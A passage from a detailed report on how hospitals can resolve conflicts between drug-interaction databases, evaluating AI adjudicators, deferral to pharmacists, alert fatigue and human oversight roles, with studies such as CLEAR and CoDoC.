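The gap is easiest to explain with another form of the formula. Let *a* be the number of pairs that both databases list, *b* and *c* the numbers that only one lists, and *d* the number that neither lists.

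κ = 2(*ad* − *bc*) / [(*a* + *b*)(*b* + *d*) + (*a* + *c*)(*c* + *d*)]

If the sample leaves out every pair that neither database lists, *d* is zero and the top of the fraction becomes −2*bc*. Kappa then can't be positive, however similar the databases are. If two databases shared 150 of 154 pairs, and each listed two that the other didn't, they would agree on 97% of the sample and still have a kappa of −0.01.

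With these counts, kappa levels off at about 0.59 as more unlisted pairs are added, so it doesn't reach 1 either. *Why Cohen's Kappa should be avoided as performance measure in classification* proves a similar limit for a simpler case in which one of the two kinds of disagreement never occurs.

The study's overall kappa of −0.126 also takes severity into account, with "not found" as a fifth category. 18 is the only number of exact matches that gives this value. The same calculation over 1,900 pairs gives a kappa of about 0.35. For a reviewer, the plain counts are more useful than any of these kappas. Of the 154 pairs, 90 appear in only one database. Of the 64 that appear in both, 18 have the same severity rating.

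### Following the more severe source

Yaowaluk and colleagues recommend following the more severe source when databases disagree, which is also the rule they put in their prompt. They cite Patel and Beckett, who noted in 2016 that many practitioners already do this.

There is a good case for the rule because it is quick, anyone can apply it, and it gives the same answer every time. It would sometimes have given the right answer before the milder source was revised to agree, as with paroxetine and tramadol in the 2019 edition of the French Thesaurus.

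The rule also makes sense when a wrong warning costs little. Let *p* be the probability that the more severe source is right, *H* the harm of ignoring a correct warning, and *C* the harm of obeying a wrong one. Avoiding the combination is the better choice when *pH* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *H*)

Suppose another drug would work almost as well, so that *H* is 19 times *C*. Then a warning is worth following even if it has only a 6% chance of being right. If *C* and *H* are equal, the warning is worth following only if it is more likely to be right than wrong.

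The rule of following the more severe source works poorly for antidotes, because withholding an antidote can cause harm. Flumazenil is the antidote to benzodiazepines, a class of sedatives that includes alprazolam. Micromedex lists flumazenil and alprazolam as contraindicated together, while WebMD lists no interaction between them. A hospital that followed Micromedex would tell its staff to withhold flumazenil from a patient who had overdosed on alprazolam.

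The American product label, Pfizer's *FLUMAZENIL*, doesn't support a blanket ban. It includes benzodiazepine overdose among the approved uses. In two trials of suspected overdose, flumazenil improved consciousness in 80% of the 148 treated patients who had definitely taken a benzodiazepine. PrescriberPoint, a website that reproduces drug labels, shows three groups of patients who must not have flumazenil:

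- people who are allergic to flumazenil or to benzodiazepines
- people who received a benzodiazepine to control a life-threatening condition, such as prolonged seizures
- people with signs of a serious overdose of cyclic antidepressants, an older type of antidepressant

Taking alprazolam doesn't by itself put a patient in any of these groups. But WebMD's missing entry would be just as misleading if a doctor took it to mean "safe". The label warns that flumazenil can cause withdrawal seizures in people who are physically dependent on benzodiazepines, and advises giving it to them only if the benefit outweighs that risk. In the overdose trials, six of 446 patients treated with flumazenil had seizures, and four of them had also taken a large dose of cyclic antidepressants. A flumazenil label on DrugCentral, a public drug database, also mentions deaths, mostly in patients who were already seriously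 ill or had taken large amounts of other drugs.

Micromedex's rating may reflect the danger to long-term users, though a doctor can't tell that from the rating alone. Someone who has taken alprazolam every day for years faces a much higher risk from flumazenil than someone who first took alprazolam that evening. The label for diazepam, another benzodiazepine (Pfizer's *Prescribing Information*), advises giving flumazenil only alongside supportive care for the overdose. Withholding flumazenil is therefore not always a disaster, but it deprives the patient of a treatment that works.

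An expert could write better advice than either database gives. The expert might advise doctors not to withhold flumazenil because of alprazolam alone, to check first for dependence, seizures and cyclic antidepressants, and to watch the patient afterwards, because flumazenil can wear off before the sedative does. An AI that may only choose between two severity ratings can't propose such advice. Yet Yaowaluk and colleagues discuss this drug pair just before they recommend following the more severe source.

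In another of the paper's examples, the rule works in the opposite direction. WebMD lists a serious interaction between clopidogrel and protamine, which reverses the anticoagulant heparin, and Micromedex lists none. The rule would make the hospital adopt WebMD's warning, even though the paper says WebMD doesn't consistently disclose its evidence.

The rule also adds many warnings. Coumau and colleagues collected interactions of six anticoagulants, of which MediQ listed 783, Pharmavista 1,031 and Lexi-Interact 1,912. A hospital that switched from MediQ alone to every warning from all three would go from 783 warnings to 2,496. Each further database can only add warnings or raise their severity, so the hospital ends up following the most cautious publisher. Yaowaluk and colleagues acknowledge that the approach may cause alert fatigue and make doctors avoid useful drug combinations.

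These drawbacks matter less if the rule applies only until an expert has reviewed the case. If the rule is used to resolve discrepancies permanently, it works best where a good alternative drug exists.

### Do models lean towards severe answers without being told to?

*Retrieval-Augmented Generative AI Versus Human-Curated Expert Systems in Drug-Drug Interaction Screening*, a preprint from May 2026, gives better evidence on this question. It compares ClinicalKey AI, an Elsevier tool that writes answers from retrieved medical literature, with LexiDrug (formerly Lexicomp). The researchers asked ClinicalKey AI about 280 common and clinically important drug pairs. Their prompt didn't tell it to prefer the more severe answer.

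| | ClinicalKey AI | LexiDrug |
|---|---|---|
| Advice to avoid the combination | 174 pairs | 110 pairs |
| Advice to modify treatment | 32 pairs | 108 pairs |
| "High" level of evidence | 85% of pairs | 23.5% of pairs |
| Time of onset given | 276 pairs | 193 pairs |
| Risk factors given | 278 pairs | 200 pairs |
| Alternative drugs named | 278 pairs | 150 pairs |

ClinicalKey AI advised avoiding the combination far more often than LexiDrug did, mostly for pairs where LexiDrug recommended a change such as a different dose. The two systems agreed on the type of mechanism for more than 99% of pairs, but this was a fairly easy test because the only choice was whether one drug changed the other's level in the body or its effect.

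The disagreement was greatest for certain cancer drugs taken with medicines that suppress stomach acid. Drugs such as erlotinib and dasatinib need acid to be absorbed, and strong acid suppressants can cut the amount that reaches the blood by 40% to 60%. ClinicalKey AI often recommended stopping the acid suppressant. The researchers accept that this is pharmacologically correct but worry that it could leave a patient's symptoms untreated or push doctors towards a less effective cancer drug.

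The preprint shows that ClinicalKey AI gives stricter advice than LexiDrug, but it doesn't show that the advice is too strict, because no expert judged which system was right on any pair. The researchers note that some of the stricter answers may rest on newer studies. The preprint hasn't been peer reviewed, and its results for one commercial tool may not apply to others.

The evidence labels are a bigger concern for a review system. LexiDrug reserves its top grades mostly for controlled trials and large studies. The researchers suspect that ClinicalKey AI rates a detailed article in a respected journal as strong evidence, even if the article describes only a few patients. A pharmacist who reads "avoid, high evidence" might accept a warning based on a handful of case reports. An evidence summary should therefore state the type of study it cites and the number of patients, so the pharmacist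 doesn't have to rely on the AI's grade.

The extra detail, especially the names of alternative drugs, could save a reviewer time. But the prompt asked ClinicalKey AI for alternatives, and the researchers recorded whether it named any without checking whether those drugs were suitable.

### CLEAR, an automatic adjudicator

*CLEAR* (Wang, Zhao and Chen, 2026) describes a system that settles conflicts between medical sources by itself. The system, released in September 2026, answers medical questions and wasn't built for drug databases, but it is a detailed example of automatic resolution.

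CLEAR answers each question in three separate ways and then compares the results.

1. The language model answers from what it learned in training.
2. It answers again with 16 passages from a fixed library of research papers, textbooks and Wikipedia articles.
3. It answers a third time with eight documents from a web search. The model rates each document's quality as high, medium or low, based on its source, its date and the type of content.
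4. A verifier, which is the same model with a different prompt, compares the three answers and their evidence. It can keep one of the answers or ask for another search.

When the verifier would accept a web answer that contradicts the other answers, the override guard requires at least one high-quality document and then runs a new search on the exact point of disagreement. CLEAR changes its answer only if that search clearly supports the web result.

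The challenge audit guards against the opposite mistake of keeping an outdated answer. It applies when the model's own answer matches the library's and the verifier has rejected the web answer. One high-quality document or two medium-quality ones are enough to reopen the question, but here too a follow-up search has to support the change.

Suppose a hospital used CLEAR to ask whether dabigatran is safe with atorvastatin. The model and the library might both indicate that no action is needed, while the web search finds a new warning. If the warning came from a blog post, it would fail the override guard and the answer would stay the same, but a new notice from a drug regulator could pass if the follow-up search supported it.

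Always preferring one kind of source would be a poor substitute for these checks. Wang and colleagues cite an analysis in which a model's own knowledge conflicted with retrieved documents in 19.2% of cases. The model was right in 47.4% of those conflicts and the documents in 52.6%.

The researchers tested CLEAR with OpenAI's o3-mini and with Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, on ten sets of test questions. The table shows scores out of 100 for five of those sets.

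| Test | o3-mini alone | With CLEAR | Qwen alone | With CLEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medical licensing questions) | 92.4 | 92.7 | 72.2 | 80.0 |
| PubMedQA (questions about research abstracts) | 79.4 | 81.6 | 78.4 | 79.2 |
| NEJM-QA (specialist board questions) | 84.1 | 85.0 | 66.6 | 73.7 |
| MedRBench (diagnosis and treatment of real cases) | 71.3 | 82.4 | 61.1 | 74.7 |
| HealthBench Hard (difficult health conversations) | 33.3 | 24.2 | 31.8 | 34.4 |

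CLEAR helped the weaker model most. It barely changed o3-mini's scores on the licensing and board questions and made its performance clearly worse on the health conversations. Wang and colleagues think the retrieved material interfered with answers that were already good. Web search without the checks hurt o3-mini more, lowering its MedQA score from 92.4 to 87.8.

The large gains on MedRBench are probably inflated. Its cases come from published reports, and CLEAR's web search found the original report for 60% to 78% of them. Wang and colleagues argue that a search should find the most relevant document, and they found no case where the search had retrieved the test question with its answer. But a pharmacist with a new discrepancy usually has no published report that contains the solution.

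Qwen may also have benefited from a stronger model, because the web search ran through OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the 126 internal medicine questions in NEJM-QA, CLEAR raised Qwen's correct answers from 81 to 95. With a different search service, the increase was from 84 to 89. The samples are small, but the results suggest that much of the gain depends on the search tool.

### What CLEAR does when it can't decide

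CLEAR cannot pass a question to a person. If the follow-up search doesn't settle a conflict, the system falls back on a default answer. It attaches a confidence signal, but Wang and colleagues say this shouldn't be read as a calibrated probability, so an answer with high confidence could still be wrong.

A hospital could add the missing step by sending every unresolved conflict to a pharmacist. CLEAR's published counts suggest that this alone would miss most errors. Qwen answered 2,428 questions on the first three tests in the table, and CLEAR ran a follow-up search for 123 of them. Qwen's final accuracy was 78.1%, so about 531 answers were wrong. Even if all 123 of those questions were answered wrongly, at least 408 errors, or 77%, came from questions that didn't trigger a follow-up search.

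In CLEAR, the same model writes all three answers, rates the web documents and judges the result, so its mistakes can pass through every stage. One version instead uses a second model to assess the web evidence, which raised Qwen's score on MedQA from 80.0 to 83.6 but slightly lowered o3-mini's.

The follow-up searches led to a changed answer in 12 of the 123 cases. Overall accuracy was 0.9 percentage points higher with the searches than without them, which is about 22 more correct answers. At most 12 of those can come from accepted changes, and the rest may come from bad changes that the searches prevented or from chance differences between runs.

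All of these tests used questions with a set answer or a scoring guide, and none involved patients. Wang and colleagues say their results don't establish that CLEAR is safe or effective in practice. The flumazenil case would be harder than most exam questions because the right advice depends on the patient.

Parts of CLEAR would still be useful in a system that leaves the decision to an expert. CLEAR keeps each answer with its evidence, so a pharmacist could see which source led to each conclusion. The override guard could also protect a hospital's existing advice. If Micromedex changed its entry on dabigatran, the AI could check whether the new entry cited evidence the pharmacist hadn't considered, and include the result when it reopened the case.

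### Choosing a level for each kind of discrepancy

A hospital doesn't have to use the same level of automation for every discrepancy. Software can automatically replace an outdated edition if it keeps a log that staff can check, because the publisher has already made the clinical decision. When patient records differ, the software needs to flag the difference for staff to follow up by phone.

An evidence summary helps most when sources give conflicting advice about treatment. Having the AI propose a resolution is harder to justify, because none of these three studies checked the AI's resolutions of real discrepancies against expert judgement. Until a team has made that check on its own system, the team has no basis for telling pharmacists how far to trust the suggestions.

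If the team includes proposals, the AI should be able to choose either source's entry, reject both, limit its advice to certain patients, or report that the evidence is inconclusive. Each proposal should quote the passages it relies on. For antidotes and other drugs without a good substitute, the proposal should also state what happens to the patient if the doctor withholds the drug.

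## Deciding which discrepancies reach an expert, and how soon

Comparing several drug databases produces more discrepancies than a hospital's pharmacists can review. *Screening for severe drug-drug interactions in patients with multiple sclerosis* covered 627 patients, whose medicines included 1,684 different interacting pairs. Stockley's, Drugs.com and MediQ all listed 318 of those pairs, which leaves 1,366 to review. Assuming two reviewers each spend 20 minutes on every pair, the work takes about 911 hours in total, or 23 weeks for one person working full-time.

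That count omits pairs that all three databases list but rate differently. Only 55 of the 318 shared pairs had the same severity rating in all three, so 1,629 pairs differ in listing or severity. Some of those differences won't affect treatment, but the ratings alone aren't enough to tell which.

### Sorting the queue

Sorting by possible harm and by the number of patients affected makes the queue much shorter.

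| Pairs sent for review | Number | Time for two reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing from a database or rated differently | 1,629 | 1,086 hours |
| Of these, severe in one or two databases | 330 | 220 hours |
| Of these, found in at least three patients | 43 | 29 hours |

Sorting the remaining 43 discrepancies by type helps. In 22 cases, at least one database doesn't list the drug pair, so the software should first check whether that database covers both drugs. MediQ has a separate label for combinations that its editors haven't assessed, but the study counted these as having no known interaction. Software that kept the label could set such cases aside.

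All three databases list the other 21 pairs but rate them differently. A queue built only from missing entries would leave them out, including aspirin with the injected anticoagulant enoxaparin, the most common severe pair in the study.

Reviewers can also settle related drug pairs together. Stockley's rates the interaction between enoxaparin and each of three blood pressure drugs (ramipril, candesartan and valsartan) as severe, while Drugs.com rates it as moderate and MediQ as mild. All four drugs can raise potassium in the blood, so one review could cover all three pairs.

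Both filters can go wrong. The severity filter depends on the databases' ratings, and most of the severe ratings come from Stockley's. Stockley's rates even paracetamol with ibuprofen as severe, though many people take them together for pain. The patient filter drops 287 severe-rated pairs because only one or two patients were taking each pair. The software could hold those cases and send each one to a pharmacist when a doctor next prescribes the combination.

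### When a review is worth its cost

A simple rule can replace fixed cut-offs. A case should go to an expert when the expected benefit of the review exceeds its cost:

(*p*₀ − *p*₁) × *H* > *R* + *D*

Here *p*₀ is the probability of a wrong answer without review, *p*₁ is the probability with review, and *H* is the harm a wrong answer would do. *R* is the effort the review takes, and *D* is the harm the delay does. *H*, *R* and *D* need the same unit, such as minutes of a reviewer's time. A harm of 1,000 then means the hospital would spend 1,000 reviewer-minutes to prevent one such error.

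Suppose a 20-minute review lowers the error rate from 2% to 0.5%. If the harm from an error is equivalent to 1,000 reviewer-minutes, the expected benefit is 0.015 × 1,000, or 15 minutes, so the review isn't worth doing. If the harm is 10,000 reviewer-minutes, the benefit is 150 minutes, and the review is worth doing unless the delay causes more than 130 minutes of harm. If the delay causes no harm, the review breaks even when the harm from an error is about 1,333 reviewer-minutes.

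The benefit of reviewing a reference discrepancy grows with the number of patients it affects. A harm of 1,000 per patient doesn't justify a review for one patient, but it does for two, because the expected benefit doubles to 30 minutes and the pharmacist still reviews the discrepancy only once. A record discrepancy affects one patient, so the harm to that patient alone has to justify the review.

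Under this rule, the value of a review depends on how much it lowers the error rate, not on how high the rate was before review. If there is so little evidence on a drug pair that a pharmacist would do no better than the AI, review has no value, however uncertain the AI's answer. That case needs better evidence or a cautious local policy.

The numbers are hard to obtain. A team can estimate the error rates by having experts review a random sample of cases, including some that would normally skip review. The hospital has to decide what value to place on harm and defend that judgement. Writing the value down at least lets others challenge it, which is harder when it is only implied by a cut-off such as "review only severe ratings".

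### Signals that an answer may be wrong

To apply the rule to individual cases, the software needs some sign of which answers are likely to be wrong. The most obvious sign is the model's own confidence, but this is useful only if it is calibrated, so that, for example, answers given with 90% confidence are right about 90% of the time.

A language model generates a confidence percentage in the same way as the rest of its text, so the number need not match its past accuracy. If a model attaches 95% confidence to 1,000 answers and only 850 are right, a rule that sends pharmacists everything below 90% misses all 150 errors. High confidence can also be justified for the claim that Micromedex advises against a combination, but not for the claim that the advice is correct. And a model that learned from an outdated label may give a wrong answer with high confidence.

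Buyers often can't check calibration from published studies. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026) notes that systematic reviews of language models in medicine rarely find studies that report uncertainty. It also cites Fanconi and van der Schaar, who found that passing medical questions from one model to another based on a confidence score did not improve cost-efficiency.

Disagreement between models is another good reason to review a case. The software can put the same discrepancy to two models and send the case to a pharmacist if their answers differ. Agreement is a weak reason to skip review, though, because models that learned from similar text can make the same mistake. A shared instruction can also make them agree, as it did in the antidote study.

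Missing data is easier to detect because the software can check for it directly. A source may have no entry for one of the drugs, or the patient's record may lack a recent kidney test. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (Van De Sijpe, Quintens and colleagues, 2022) examined alerts that doctors had overridden at a large Belgian teaching hospital. Of these alerts, 3,959 concerned two drugs that can both prolong the QT interval, a measure on the heart tracing linked to dangerous rhythms. Pharmacists intervened in 146 cases because the interval was prolonged or because nobody had recorded it while the patient was taking both drugs. Software could detect both situations from the patient's record.

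### Learning when to defer

A developer can learn from past cases what a confidence score means instead of simply trusting it. *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022; journal version 2023) describes CoDoC, a system that does this for medical images. CoDoC works alongside an existing diagnostic AI without changing it.

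1. The developer collects past cases, each with the AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true diagnosis.
2. CoDoC estimates how well the clinician and the AI each perform at every score. It smooths the estimates across neighbouring scores because few cases share exactly the same one.
3. CoDoC sends new cases to a clinician if their scores fall where clinicians do better. The developer chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms.

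CoDoC works even if the AI's scores aren't calibrated. For example, if clinicians outperform the AI on cases scored between 0.4 and 0.6, CoDoC refers those cases to clinicians.

The researchers tested CoDoC on past breast scans from 25,856 women in England, where two readers normally examine each scan and a third may settle disagreements. CoDoC found as many cancers as this process while reducing human readings from 2.1 to 0.7 per case. Callbacks for more tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women. The abstract reports 25% fewer false positives, but the specificities in the results table (96.1% and 96.9%) imply about 20% fewer.

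CoDoC also worked fairly well in a new setting. At an American screening centre, the diagnostic AI was less accurate than in England, but after adjustment on local cases, CoDoC still outperformed both the AI alone and a single reader. As few as 40 local cases were enough for an improvement. That might encourage a hospital with few adjudicated discrepancies, but disagreements between databases usually lack a reference answer comparable to a scan's true diagnosis, which a biopsy can confirm.

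In tuberculosis screening, CoDoC improved the results of three commercial AI systems that read chest X-rays, but not those of the two strongest. Even when Dvijotham and colleagues let it learn from the test cases, it had almost no room to improve on those two, because their scores didn't show when a radiologist would do better. A developer can run the same check on past discrepancies before basing a routing rule on confidence.

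These simulations used past readings and tested substitutive use, in which the AI decided alone whenever CoDoC didn't refer a case. A system that keeps the decision with a pharmacist could use the same method to choose which cases get a full review and which get a quick check, but it would save less time.

Later work has had mixed results. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for staging liver scarring that reduced the need for a radiologist's assessment by 74% to 92%. Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, used 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. A method that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was right 92.0% of the time, which was no better than the AI alone and slightly worse than radiologists who always had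 AI help (92.3%).

Accuracy rose to 97.5% when the software had a third option, a radiologist with AI help. The software sent 38% of cases to a radiologist. The best version used only the condition the reader was looking for, and adding the image didn't help. This suggests that much of the gain came from learning which option was best for each condition. For drug discrepancies, a simple rule for each type of case might therefore work as well as a complicated model.

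The result has some weaknesses. Sun and colleagues had to pool the radiologists' readings into one imaginary expert because different radiologists had read different images. They repeated the test on two larger sets of X-rays, but simulated the AI-assisted readings.

### How clinicians react when the AI defers

Simulations of deferral usually assume that clinicians who receive a case without an AI answer behave as if the AI didn't exist. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 American clinicians. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and decided whether to treat for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. Each clinician did three cases alone and then six with AI. Half, chosen at random, saw every AI prediction. For the other half, the software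 replaced unreliable predictions with a message that the model deferred to the clinician.

| Decisions where the AI was likely to be wrong | Correct | Needed treatment missed | Unneeded treatment given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| AI prediction shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| AI deferred | 55% | 42% | 41% |

Hiding the bad predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed treatments. The overall difference between 62% and 55% wasn't statistically significant, but the increase in missed treatments was. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the message as a sign that the condition was absent, even though the clinicians had to confirm beforehand that it did not mean this. Most of the effect came from clinicians who had never used such tools in practice, but the study was too small to establish that they differed from the others.

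The experiment tested deferral under favourable conditions, because the researchers knew the true diagnoses and hid every wrong prediction, while a real system would miss some wrong predictions. All participants also did the cases without AI first, so fatigue may explain part of the decline.

A pharmacist who receives a discrepancy without a proposed resolution could wrongly assume that the AI found nothing serious. The system should show why there is no proposal, for example because neither source gives its evidence.

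### Rare problems and alert fatigue

The rarer real problems are, the more review time each one takes to find. The table assumes 1,000 cases, a sensitivity of 100%, a specificity of 90% and one reviewer who spends 20 minutes on each flag.

| Cases with a real problem | Real flags | False flags | Flags that are real | Review time per real problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 90 | 53% | 38 minutes |
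| 5% | 50 | 95 | 34% | 58 minutes |
| 1% | 10 | 99 | 9% | 218 minutes |

A stricter detector shortens the queue but may miss real problems. If only 1% of cases have a real problem, raising specificity to 98% while sensitivity falls to 90% cuts the queue from 109 flags to about 29. This saves reviewers 1,600 minutes but misses one real problem. Under the routing rule, the change is worthwhile only if the harm from missing that problem is valued at less than 1,600 reviewer-minutes.

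When most flags are irrelevant, clinicians tend to override them, as happens with drug interaction alerts in hospitals. O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed (2025) pooled published studies in *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance*, a preprint that hasn't been peer reviewed, and found that clinicians overrode 79.8% of interaction alerts on average. Rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%. The share of overrides judged inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%. Only five of the 44 studies in the review assessed clinical outcomes.

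Clinicians may override alerts because the alerts are wrong, so a high override rate doesn't prove that they have stopped paying attention. At the Belgian hospital, doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed 14,320 of the overrides and thought that only 453 (3.2%) needed a recommendation to the doctor.

Half of the alerts came from one design fault. The software looked for interacting drugs prescribed within seven days of each other, so it raised an alert whenever a doctor switched a patient from one anticoagulant to another. Pharmacists reviewed 8,159 overrides of such alerts and found that the patient was still on both drugs in only 88. The doctors accepted the pharmacists' recommendation in all 88. Turning the alert off would have missed these cases, but checking whether the two prescriptions overlapped could have caught them and spared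 the pharmacists about 8,000 reviews.

Evidence on alert fatigue is weaker. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* cites a study of British hospitals by Slight and colleagues. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported a greater loss of vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than ten. The study relied partly on the nurses' own reports and can't show that the alerts caused these differences. If they did, each needless flag makes the reviewer's next review less reliable, in addition to taking 20 minutes.

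Most of this evidence comes from alerts that interrupt people during other work. Pharmacists whose job is to review discrepancies may tolerate more false flags, but they can still tire of them. Settling discrepancies could also reduce the alerts doctors see. *Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* lists inconsistent drug databases among the reasons for high override rates.

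The Belgian hospital already does some of this work. A group of its physicians and pharmacists re-grades the database's more serious interactions for local use. One decision by the group can change thousands of later alerts, because the grade determines how an alert appears. A doctor who wants to override a "very severe" alert must type a reason and enter a password. A "severe" alert pops up but needs no reason, and the rest appear only in an information bar.

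*Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that alerts requiring a response stopped a much larger share of prescriptions than alerts doctors could ignore. Rule-based software at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai flagged 123,914 prescriptions in 2024. Reminders, which doctors could ignore, stopped 1% of the prescriptions they covered. Warnings, which required a change or a written reason, stopped 54%, and mandatory alerts stopped 97%. The levels covered different kinds of error, and a stopped prescription wasn't necessarily a wrong one, so these rates don't measure safety. They suggest that doctors will rarely change a prescription because of a notice they can ignore.

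A rule change can suddenly increase the number of flags. In April 2024, pharmacists at the same hospital revised the dose rules for a nasal spray given to children aged 3 to 11. Flags for that spray rose from between two and four a month to 3,022 in May. An update to a drug database could have the same effect on a discrepancy queue. The team should therefore test a new rule or edition on past cases before switching it on, and group the resulting flags so that a pharmacist can settle them together.

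### What happens while a case waits

A case waiting for review needs an interim default, the advice that applies until someone decides. At a Shanghai hospital, when a doctor gave a reason for keeping a prescription despite a warning, an online pharmacist had 30 seconds to respond before the software issued the prescription. Of the 1,384 prescriptions sent to pharmacists, 295 timed out, and the hospital eventually issued 221 of those.

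Treating silence as approval avoids delays in the clinic and may be reasonable for minor problems. With a dangerous combination, though, it means the prescription is approved when the timer runs out, even if no pharmacist has reviewed it. Blocking the prescription until someone responds may leave the patient without a needed drug. Following the more severe source in the meantime can do the same harm, as with flumazenil.

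The default should therefore depend on what the patient stands to lose from waiting, and the deadline on when the next dose or decision is due. One possible arrangement for the cases discussed earlier is:

| Case | Interim default | Deadline | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apixaban is on the pharmacy's list but not the hospital's | The nurse asks the patient and calls the pharmacy | Before the evening dose | The doctor on duty decides |
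| A doctor wants to add atorvastatin for a patient on dabigatran | The doctor sees both entries and may wait or choose another statin | A few days | A second pharmacist takes the case |
| A patient already takes both drugs | The patient continues both, with monitoring for bleeding | The same day | The on-call pharmacist phones the doctor |
| A patient may need flumazenil for an overdose | The doctor decides at once | None | A pharmacist reviews the case afterwards |

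In the third case, stopping dabigatran while the pharmacist reads the evidence could cause a clot, so the default is to continue the drug. The software should show the doctor that a review is under way and when to expect an answer.

Escalation, which passes an unanswered case to someone else, has to work at night and at weekends. The Belgian pharmacists write their recommendations in the patient's record and also phone the doctor if the risk may be severe. But their service doesn't run on Sundays, so a case that arrives late on Saturday could wait until Monday unless someone else is on call.

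Escalation should also cover cases where a doctor rejects a pharmacist's decision. The Shanghai pharmacists disapproved 220 prescriptions, and doctors rejected that decision in 60 cases. The rules let doctors proceed if they gave a reason, and the hospital issued 58 of those 60 prescriptions. The doctors may have been right, but when the risk is serious, a third person should review the disagreement before the patient takes the drug.

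In an emergency, the doctor needs a way to bypass the queue. The software can show any earlier decision on the drug pair and the relevant passages from both sources without first asking for a password or a written reason. A pharmacist should review the case the next working day and check that staff aren't using the emergency path to avoid ordinary reviews.

Hospitals can also settle many emergency questions in advance, so that the advice is ready when a patient arrives with an overdose. In the antidote study, Micromedex and WebMD differed on listing or severity for 136 pairs. If two reviewers each spent 20 minutes on every pair, the review would take about 91 hours of their combined time.

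## Who reviews, in what role, and under what rules

When a hospital settles an emergency question in advance, the person who writes the advice usually isn't the one who uses it. A pharmacist might decide how staff should handle flumazenil and alprazolam months before a doctor relies on that decision during an overdose. The pharmacist has time to read the studies, which the doctor doesn't, but never meets the patient. A hospital that calls both jobs "human review" can easily lose track of who decided what.

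### Six oversight roles

| Role | What the person sees | What the person decides | What the person answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treating prescriber or pharmacist | The patient, the record, the flag and any earlier decision | What this patient receives | This patient's treatment |
| Adjudicator | Both sources and the studies behind them | Which source the hospital follows, if any | The local advice and the reasons for it |
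| Second reviewer | The same evidence, without the adjudicator's answer | The same question, separately | An independent judgement |
| Auditor | A sample of closed cases, including some that no person reviewed | Whether to reopen a case or report a pattern | Choosing and checking the sample properly |
| Owner of the local knowledge base | Every current decision, with its sources and expiry date | When a decision goes live and when it comes down | Software that applies each decision as written |
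| Oversight committee | Audit results, incidents and proposed changes | Whether the system runs, changes or stops | The choice to use it at all |

The treating clinician handles record discrepancies, such as apixaban appearing on a pharmacy's list but not on the hospital's. The clinician must also be free to depart from local advice on a reference discrepancy, because the adjudicator wrote that advice without knowing the patient.

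A small mistake by the knowledge base owner can do a lot of harm, even when the adjudicators' decision is correct. Suppose they decide that patients on dabigatran should avoid atorvastatin only if their kidney function is poor, and the owner enters "avoid" without the condition. Every doctor who prescribes the pair is then told to avoid it, even if the patient's kidney function is good. An adjudicator should therefore check how the decision appears on the prescriber's screen before it goes live.

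A small hospital may not have six people available. The adjudicator can also own the knowledge base, but someone else, perhaps a pharmacist from a neighbouring hospital, has to be the second reviewer and auditor.

The committee's role resembles that of the governance body described in *Artificial intelligence in pharmacovigilance* (2025), a report on using AI to monitor medicines for side effects. The report, from the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS), advises organisations to appoint a governance body with members from all the groups involved, possibly including the software vendor. That body names an accountable person for each phase of the system's life, reviews the system at set intervals, and has measures ready to intervene or disable it.

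A committee that meets monthly can't respond to a problem at night, so it should let the on-call pharmacist suspend the system. It also has to decide in advance what doctors will see after a shutdown. The safest choice is probably to show the original database entries and any local decisions experts have already made, since those don't depend on the AI.

### Approving every case or supervising by exception

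CIOMS takes its terms for human oversight from the European Commission's ethics guidelines. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision. With a human on the loop, the system works more independently, while people help design it and monitor how it runs. A human in command decides whether, when and how to use the system.

In an in-the-loop arrangement, a pharmacist decides every discrepancy, and nothing changes until then. Under supervision by exception, the software closes routine cases itself and refers unusual ones for human review. Its use is substitutive for the cases it closes, even if the hospital describes the whole system as supportive.

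Supervision by exception suits routine updates, such as a new edition of the French Thesaurus, much better than conflicting treatment advice. CIOMS recommends matching the amount of oversight to the risk. If an organisation runs a major process with no human in or on the loop, CIOMS expects a risk assessment that justifies it.

The weakness of supervision by exception is that the software chooses the exceptions. If it misreads a case and considers it routine, no one sees the mistake unless an auditor happens to draw that case. The chance of drawing no errors in a random sample of *n* closed cases, when a share *e* of them is wrong, is:

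(1 − *e*)ⁿ

If 2% of closed cases are wrong, an auditor who checks 50 has a 36% chance of finding no errors. The auditor has to check about 149 cases for a 95% chance of catching at least one, which would take a hospital that audits ten cases a month more than a year. It makes sense to add cases from the decisions that affect the most patients and, as CIOMS advises, from whatever part of the system has just changed.

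A pharmacist who must approve every case may miss a bad proposal after approving hundreds of sound ones, because, as CIOMS notes, people are more likely to miss errors that occur very rarely. A hospital can still use approval for serious cases, but it shouldn't assume that reviewers examined every case they signed.

### How experts judge interaction evidence

Adjudicators need a shared method, or they will repeat the disagreements between the databases. *Consensus Recommendations for Systematic Evaluation of Drug–Drug Interaction Evidence for Clinical Decision Support* (Scheife and colleagues, 2015) aims to provide one. A workgroup of 18 specialists in pharmacology, drug information and decision support developed the recommendations. The paper also addresses how much evidence it takes to extend a warning from one drug to its whole class, a problem behind many false contradictions.

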